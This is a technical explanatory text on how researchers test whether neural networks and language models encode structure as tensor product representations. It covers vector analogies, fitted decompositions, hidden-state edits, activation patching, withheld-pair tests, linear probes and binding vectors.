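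Word content may mask weak information about roles, as McCoy and colleagues suspected in their four sentence encoders. The role information may be weak because the training tasks didn't require much structure. They point out that a model that ignored word order had done well on natural language inference. Their digit networks showed a similar effect. When the task was to sort the digits, which makes their original order irrelevant, a bag-of-words TPR worked nearly as well as any other (89% compared with at most 92%).

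Faintness doesn't break an analogy by itself, since an exactly additive code passes however small its role vectors are. The trouble comes when the word content isn't quite additive and its errors are larger than the whole contribution of order. The solution is to choose pairs in which the word content cancels before the comparison:

the doctor will see the chef - the chef will see the doctor = the doctor will help the chef - the chef will help the doctor.

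A bag of words makes both offsets zero. With subject and object roles, both are

W vec((f(doctor) - f(chef)) ⊗ (r(subject) - r(object))).

If the offsets are short and nearly equal, the network encodes order weakly but systematically. If they are clearly longer than rounding error but point in unrelated directions, its encoding of order depends on the verb.

### No systematic structure

An encoder could give every input an arbitrary vector. Relative residuals would then be around √2 for every kind of quadruple, and an additive fit would do no better than chance. For Zhang and McCoy's sentences, a chance-level fit would explain about 0.5% of the variance, so even the language models' encodings, which their TPRs fit less closely, are far from arbitrary.

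An analyst can rule out only the codes they have thought of, so proving that a network has no structure is difficult. McCoy and colleagues trained a copying network that reads and writes digits in both directions, and none of their six role schemes fitted it well. They suggest that the network might use an untested role scheme, a structured code other than a TPR, or no robust code at all. It copied only 83% of sequences correctly, compared with 99.9% for the left-to-right version, so the last explanation is more plausible than it would be for an accurate network. A network that handles new combinations reliably must encode them in some systematic way. Failed linear probes don't show that a network lacks such an encoding, because fitted TPRs have captured codes that these probes missed.

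### One layer and one position

A failed analogy rejects only one additive hypothesis about the hidden state at one layer and one token position. The network may still have compositional structure, and it may pass the same test at another layer or position. In Guo and colleagues' tests of a sentence encoder, additive structure grew stronger with depth and then declined at the top layer, which is often the only layer analysts test.

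In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) show how much the encoding can change within a single model. Asked which month is six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 at layer 18 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. When they transferred the relevant part of the model's state into an ordinary addition prompt, in over 60% of cases the model gave the expected sum, sometimes with an extra 100, and it never answered with a month.

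The starting month lies on a circle at its own token across the layers. At the last token, Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. Someone looking for the twelve-month circle at that token in layer 18 would not find it, even though the model has already done the addition.

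## Checking analogies against fitted decompositions and interventions

An analogy compares only four encodings, so researchers also fit a TPR to thousands of encodings, and they edit hidden states to see whether the network's behaviour changes as the TPR predicts.

### Fitting a TPR to a network

The analyst first chooses a role scheme, which turns each input into a list of filler-role pairs. The filler vectors, role vectors, W and b start at random values, and together they give an encoding for each input. Gradient descent then adjusts them, without changing the network, to reduce the mean squared distance between these encodings and the network's own.

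In 2018, McCoy and colleagues used filler and role vectors of length 20 for their digit networks. The matrix W mapped the resulting 400 numbers to 60, the size of the hidden state. With bidirectional roles, about 25,000 parameters were fitted to 40,000 encodings, or 2.4 million numbers.

They scored the fit by putting it in place of the encoder:

substitution accuracy = the share of test inputs for which decode(fitted encoding) is the correct output.

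Neither the decoder nor the fitted TPR receives further training, so the decoder must process vectors from an encoder it was not trained with.

The analogy 4,6,2 - 4,6 = 3,9,2 - 3,9 involves five left-to-right bindings. A fit with left-to-right roles needs a vector for each of 60 bindings, and each vector has to work in every sequence that contains its binding. If a 6 in second position contributed something quite different after a 4 than after a 3, no single vector could fit both cases.

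The table gives substitution accuracies, averaged over five training runs, for networks that read and write from left to right. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the two ends, so 4,3,6,5,1,3 becomes 4,3,3,1,6,5.

| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Tree position | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
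| Reversing | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Sorting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Interleaving | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The copying results agree with the analogies in the online demonstration, but analogies are biased towards coarse role schemes and fits towards fine ones. Bidirectional roles can reproduce any left-to-right code by giving the same vector to all roles with the same count from the left, so a perfect bidirectional fit doesn't show that the network encodes position from both ends. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2026 paper, where they looked for any TPR that works rather than the simplest one.

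Using analogies together with fitted decompositions narrows down which roles an encoding might use. For example, if a decomposition with bidirectional roles fits well, analogies between sequences of different lengths can show whether the encoding depends on position counted from the right.

The fits also help show whether training produced the roles, which equal-length analogies leave open. All four rows of the table come from the same encoder architecture, yet copying led to mostly left-to-right roles and reversing to mostly right-to-left ones. When McCoy and colleagues paired this encoder with a decoder that writes along a tree, tree roles scored 0.88 on copying and left-to-right roles 0.05. The encoder's architecture alone can't explain these differences.

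A good fit doesn't show which operation binds fillers to roles. McCoy and colleagues also tried replacing the tensor product with coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication of filler and role vectors. With vectors of length 60, this matched the reversing network as well as the tensor product did, at 99%. Even this simpler model can give every binding its own vector, since there are 60 coordinates and 60 right-to-left bindings.

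Zhang and McCoy fitted decompositions and tested analogies on the same six recurrent networks. Substitution accuracy averaged 99.97%, and analogies retrieved the right sequence 99.2% of the time. Their sentence models had no decoder to substitute into, so they reported R², the share of the variance in the encodings that the fit reproduces. It was 0.94 for ModernBERT, 0.92 for EmbeddingGemma and 0.90 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, but 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.71 for Qwen3-8B and 0.64 for OLMo-2-13B. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because the vector at the period was not trained to represent a sentence.

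### Learning the role scheme

A fit can fail because the analyst chose the wrong roles. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues addressed this with ROLE, a method that learns the roles along with the vectors, in *Discovering the compositional structure of vector representations with role learning networks* (2020). A small recurrent network assigns each input element a weighted mixture of role vectors, and penalties in the training objective push each mixture towards a single role. Soulos and colleagues applied ROLE to a recurrent network trained on SCAN, the task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions.

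This flexibility makes a good fit less informative. If an element's role could depend on everything else in the input, each sequence could have its own set of bindings, and a TPR could reproduce almost any code. The analyst can check the roles that ROLE assigns by working out which new quadruples should form analogies under them and testing those quadruples on the network's real encodings.

### Lists and sentences in seven language models

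In 2026, McCoy and colleagues fitted TPRs to seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They read the vector at the period after lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and longer sentences with varied grammar.

Since these models have no component that turns one vector back into a sentence, the researchers trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the text from the period's vector. It reconstructed every simple sentence. It typically got more than 85% of the lists and more than half of the complex sentences exactly right. They then gave it encodings from fitted TPRs instead:

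- For simple sentences, a TPR with the roles subject, verb and object scored 100%.
- For lists, bidirectional roles did about as well as the real encodings. Roles based on the preceding word did much worse, despite there being 301 of them and only 12 bidirectional ones.
- For complex sentences, bidirectional roles clearly beat grammatical ones. They did so even when the researchers retrained the decoder to produce a grammatical tree instead of the sentence.

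The period's vector therefore seems to record word order more than grammar. If so, a subject analogy could fail with that vector when only one pair of sentences begins with "tomorrow".

On complex sentences, the decoder was more accurate with fitted encodings than with the real ones it had been trained on. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model implements a tensor product representation (TPR) imperfectly and that the fit removes the noise.

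But the fitted TPR receives the correct words and positions as input, so it can supply information that a particular hidden state lacks. Suppose the period's vector encodes an adjective strongly in some sentences and weakly in others. The fitted TPR would encode the adjective at an average strength every time, which might be enough for the decoder. High substitution accuracy can therefore hide irregularities that would show up in the residuals of analogies between real encodings.

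Before fitting, the researchers rescaled every coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because a few coordinates with very large values can dominate a language model's vectors. The same rescaling can be applied before testing analogies. It keeps exact analogies exact, because it applies the same linear map and shift to every encoding, and it prevents a few large coordinates from determining the residual.

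### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

Reconstructing a sentence from the period's vector shows what information the vector contains, but not whether the language model uses it. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced the hidden states of GPT-OSS while it performed six tasks in four domains. The tasks were arithmetic problems such as 7 + -6 * 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, making English sentences passive, changing their tense, and turning them into questions.

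They fitted a separate TPR to each of GPT-OSS's 25 layers. At every layer, they replaced the vectors of each token that varied between problems or came after one that did, and then let the model write its answer. With the best role scheme, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task, with the largest gap on arithmetic.

In this scheme, each token's vector contains one binding for that token and one for each earlier token. Each role combines the position of the bound token with the position of the token whose vector holds the binding, such as "subject noun, as recorded at the object's adjective". Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse, so the hidden states appear to combine many bindings.

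These results are compatible with the finding that slot analogies fail for states in Llama-3.1-8B that hold a computed date. The researchers replaced vectors only at tokens before GPT-OSS begins its response. The model then generates a marker that opens the message before it generates the answer, so it can compute the answer at tokens whose vectors the researchers did not replace. A good fit to the input therefore doesn't mean that the computed result is also additive.

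### Editing hidden states

If a hidden state is a TPR, an analyst can change one filler by subtracting its binding and adding another:

edited h = h + W vec((f(new) - f(old)) ⊗ r).

Zhang and McCoy used the same computed offset for analogies, but here the test is whether the network behaves as if its input had changed. Soulos and colleagues introduced such edits as "constituent surgery". McCoy and colleagues found that the edits worked almost every time in networks that copied, reversed or interleaved letters.

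An edit can also keep the filler and change its role:

edited h = h + W vec(f ⊗ (r(new) - r(old))).

Applied to "The economists stopped the polite tourists", an edit of this kind should make the model respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In GPT-OSS, several edits that changed roles were reliable:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
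| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

The researchers tested 31 types of edit, including filler changes, and the average accuracy was 90.3%. Because the fitted TPRs place information about each word in the vectors of later tokens, an edit had to change many vectors across the model's layers. When the researchers edited only the token concerned, filler changes worked almost as well, but role changes became much less accurate. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word's token and to spread information about its role over many tokens. An analogy test at a single token could therefore detect fillers well but miss much of the information about roles.

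In the passive and tense tasks, edits that followed the sentence's grammar were far more accurate than edits that followed only word order. Edits like these are strong evidence that the model uses structural information, because they change its output in a specific, predicted way.

Successful interventions still don't show that fillers and roles are separate parts of the encoding. To move "polite" between subject and object, the fitted decomposition needs one vector for "polite" as the subject's adjective and another for "polite" as the object's adjective. If the fitting data included both pairs, the edit can work even when those two vectors are unrelated.

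Zhang and McCoy tested another kind of intervention, activation patching, in which a researcher copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. One prompt was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". The other prompt had "actor" in place of "linguist". Copying the right hidden state from the first run into the second should change the answer from "actor" to "linguist". The token where this worked shifted from the subject in early layers to the end of the prompt in late layers.

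They then constructed patches from fitted TPRs. A constructed patch adds a predicted difference, such as the change from "actor" to "linguist" as subject, to a real hidden state. The effects of constructed and ordinary patches had a correlation of at least 0.9998 across layers and tokens in all three language models.

The near-perfect agreement is weaker evidence of a good fit than it might seem. The constructed patch changes only the predicted difference and keeps the rest of the real hidden state, including whatever the TPR fails to reproduce. Patching also probably has almost no effect at many combinations of layer and token with either method, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The experiment supports additive offsets for subjects, but replacing the complete hidden state is a harder test of the TPR.

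### Withheld pairs and the reuse of fillers

An analogy can't test whether a network reuses its fillers. The inputs a and d together must have the same bindings as b and c together, so every binding in the predicted input already occurs in one of the other three. For example, to predict the encoding of a sequence with C in third position, the analyst needs another sequence with C in third position.

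Withholding some filler-role pairs from a fit tests whether it can predict them from the other pairs. McCoy and colleagues fitted tensor product representations to letter sequences that never had C in third position, among other missing pairs, and tested them on sequences that did. The withheld pairs were in the network's training data but not in the data used for the fit. If the network reuses fillers across positions, the fit can predict its vector for C in third position by combining an estimate of C from other positions with an estimate of third position from other letters. The fit has no basis for this prediction if that vector is unrelated to the network's other vectors.

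The researchers checked this reasoning on models whose internal structure they knew. The fits predicted withheld pairs when a model reused its fillers, but not otherwise.

The score needs a demanding baseline, because a fit can succeed without encoding where the withheld letters belong. Suppose it reproduces the familiar letters in their places and encodes only that C, the one remaining letter, is also present. The decoder can then put C in the only empty place. With n withheld pairs, there are n! ways to arrange the remaining letters, so the best possible accuracy without reuse is 1/n!, or 100% for one withheld pair, 50% for two and 17% for three.

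For larger numbers of withheld pairs, the fits were well above this baseline for all the letter networks except a transformer that interleaved its input. The fits to the periods' vectors also exceeded it in all seven language models, as did the fits to GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. These results are evidence against a code with a separate, unrelated vector for every pair, which neither analogies nor ordinary fits can rule out.

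Zhang and McCoy withheld one symbol in each of six positions. Their test sequences contained at least one withheld pair.

| Network | Copying, substitution accuracy | Reversing, substitution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM | 96.3% | 94.6% |
| Gated recurrent unit | 82.3% | 91.0% |

If the sequences were otherwise random, about 88% of them contained exactly one withheld pair. Averaging 1/n! over all the sequences then gives a baseline of about 94%. The simple recurrent networks score clearly above it, the LSTMs slightly above it, and the gated recurrent units below it. A score below the baseline doesn't rule out reuse, since the baseline assumes a perfect guess from everything else in the encoding.

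The degree of reuse is easier to judge from the variance in the encodings. A fit that replaced each withheld vector with the average vector for its position would lose about 0.19 of R². The fits to the gated recurrent units lost 0.05 to 0.06, and the others lost at most 0.013, so all these fits evidently predicted most of what the withheld symbols contributed.

However, R² alone can't distinguish reuse across roles from a bag of words. If "linguist" added the same vector to a sentence in every role, a fit trained on it only as a subject would predict it perfectly as an object. This limits Zhang and McCoy's sentence test, in which they withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. The average R² for the three embedding models fell only from 0.97 to 0.95, but they reported no measure of whether the fits put the nouns in the right roles.

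The number of dimensions in the filler vectors also matters. If a fit's filler vectors are linearly independent and its role vectors are too, W can give a withheld pair any vector without affecting the pairs in the training set. A correct prediction then depends on the training procedure being biased towards solutions with shared structure. McCoy and colleagues found that L2,1 regularisation helped. This penalty tends to set whole rows or columns of a matrix to zero, which may have forced different fillers to share dimensions.

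Shortening the filler vectors forces this sharing. For the 2018 reversing network, McCoy and colleagues varied the lengths of both kinds of vector. With filler vectors of length three for the ten digits, the fit still scored 82%, compared with 99% for length ten. Three dimensions can't hold ten independent vectors, so the fit had to use the same relations between digits in every position. Its success suggests that the network also used largely the same relations in every position.

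Reuse can come from the architecture as well as from training. The linear recurrent network described earlier multiplies the same vector Ux by a different power of A in each position, so even an untrained copy reuses its fillers. A withheld-pair test therefore needs the same untrained controls as an analogy test to show that training produced the reuse. R² can be compared between trained and untrained networks because it doesn't require a working decoder.

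Reuse in the encodings also doesn't guarantee that a network can handle new combinations. In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) found that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop shared structure only for the pairs in its training data. Their tests withheld some pairs from the fit, but not from the network's training.

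### Additive codes that linear probes can't read

Analogies test whether the contributions from different slots combine by addition. A linear probe can still fail on an encoding that satisfies every analogy, because the probe has to distinguish one slot's contribution from the others.

For example, the linear recurrent network with A = 0.1 and U = 1 satisfies every right-to-left analogy. It encodes 4,6,2 as 2 + 0.6 + 0.04 = 2.64.

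A linear probe gives each digit a score of the form (weight · encoding + constant) and picks the digit with the highest score. When the encoding is a single number, each digit can win on only one continuous interval. That is enough to identify the last digit, because sequences ending in 2, for example, always have encodings from 2 up to 3. But the encodings of sequences with a 6 in the middle fall into ten separate ranges, such as 0.60–0.69, 1.60–1.69 and 2.60–2.69. If all sequences are equally likely, no linear probe can identify the middle digit correctly more than 19% of the time.

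A decoder that works in steps avoids this difficulty. It reads 2 from 2.64, subtracts it, and multiplies the remainder by ten to get 6.4, which makes the next digit, 6, readable. It then repeats these steps for the remaining digits.

Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) described a learned code of this kind in *Recurrent neural networks learn to store and generate sequences using non-linear representations*. They trained gated recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the smallest ones represented each position by an order of magnitude instead of a direction. Larger networks learned codes that were easier to read linearly. The magnitude-based code is non-linear in the sense that reading it takes several steps, although the contributions can still be additive.

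Zhang and McCoy found that probes performed poorly on much larger gated networks, with 256 units. The table gives the percentage of symbols their trained probes identified correctly at each input position.

| Network and task | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated recurrent unit, copying | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| Gated recurrent unit, reversing | 58.7 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
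| LSTM, copying | 100.0 | 97.8 | 91.1 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 96.2 |
| LSTM, reversing | 65.9 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 87.1 | 98.9 | 100.0 |

The decoders of the reversing networks produce the sixth symbol first and the first symbol last, and the probes get worse in the same order. The copying networks show a weaker, opposite pattern, except that the probes partly recover at the newest symbol. We would expect this if the decoder reads the most prominent symbol, removes it and moves on to the next. It doesn't prove that these networks encode position by magnitude, since overlapping directions could have a similar effect.

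The encodings' 256 dimensions are more than enough to keep every slot separate, so lack of space doesn't explain the probes' low accuracy. Some of the trained probes may also be less accurate than the best possible linear probe. This was true for the first position in the reversing LSTM, where the probe constructed from the fitted TPR was right 75.6% of the time, about ten percentage points more often than the trained one.

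Probes can also succeed where analogies fail, so a successful probe is not evidence that slots combine additively. In the example with "carry", "kick", "ball" and "bucket", the first coordinate was 2 for "carry" and at least 6 for "kick", while the second was 1 for "ball" and at least 5 for "bucket". A threshold on each coordinate identifies both words every time, yet the analogy had a relative residual of 0.82.

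### Binding vectors in language models

A language model often has to keep track of pairs in its prompt. After reading "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand", it should know which country belongs to Alice. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence that models attach a matching tag to the two members of each pair. They call the tags binding ID vectors. In simplified form, for pair number k:

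h(name) = f(name) + s(k),

h(country) = g(country) + t(k).

Here s(1) and t(1) are the tags for the first pair, and s(2) and t(2) are the tags for the second. The model finds Alice's country by matching its tag to hers. The researchers could make a model swap the two people's countries by adding s(2) - s(1) to Alice's vector and subtracting it from Bob's.

These tags add to the filler, while a TPR multiplies filler and role. Addition would fail if the model summed all the names into one vector, because the sum wouldn't record which name had which tag. It works here because each token keeps its own vector. It also leads to a stronger analogy than a TPR does:

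h(Alice, 1) - h(Alice, 2) = h(Bob, 1) - h(Bob, 2).

Both sides equal s(1) - s(2) for any person. In a TPR, moving Alice from one role to another changes the encoding by W vec(f(Alice) ⊗ (r(1) - r(2))), which depends on Alice's vector, so the corresponding equation for Bob generally fails. To run the test, the analyst would read each name's vector in prompts that put the name in the first pair and in prompts that put it in the second, keeping the token's absolute position fixed.

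Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that a low-dimensional part of the hidden state encodes the order in which entities appear. Editing this part changed which attribute the model gave for an entity. This is consistent with additive tags that represent an entity's place in the order.

Later work suggests that such tags are only one of several mechanisms. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2026), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how nine models retrieve paired items from prompts of different lengths. Retrieval by position worked well for short lists but became unreliable in the middle of longer ones. The models supplemented it by using the content of the partner, for example finding "Ann" through "pie" after reading "Ann loves pie", and by using a direct pointer to the item itself.

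A tag that depends on content breaks the analogy between Alice and Bob. If Alice's vector also contains information about her pairing with France, moving her to another pair changes more than s(k), and the change depends on her new partner. Swapping the order of complete pairs, so that Alice keeps France and Bob keeps Thailand, would test the positional tag while holding the partners fixed. Exchanging only the countries can't affect the names' vectors in a model that reads from left to right, because each name comes before its country. To test for partner information, the analyst would have to put the countries first or read the vectors at the countries.

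Two-pair prompts make the additive account look better than it is, since position works well in short lists. A fairer test would use longer lists and report the residual at each position. Large residuals in the middle would suggest that the tags themselves change. If the residuals stayed small while retrieval got worse, the tags would still be additive, and neighbouring tags would probably be too similar for the model to tell apart.
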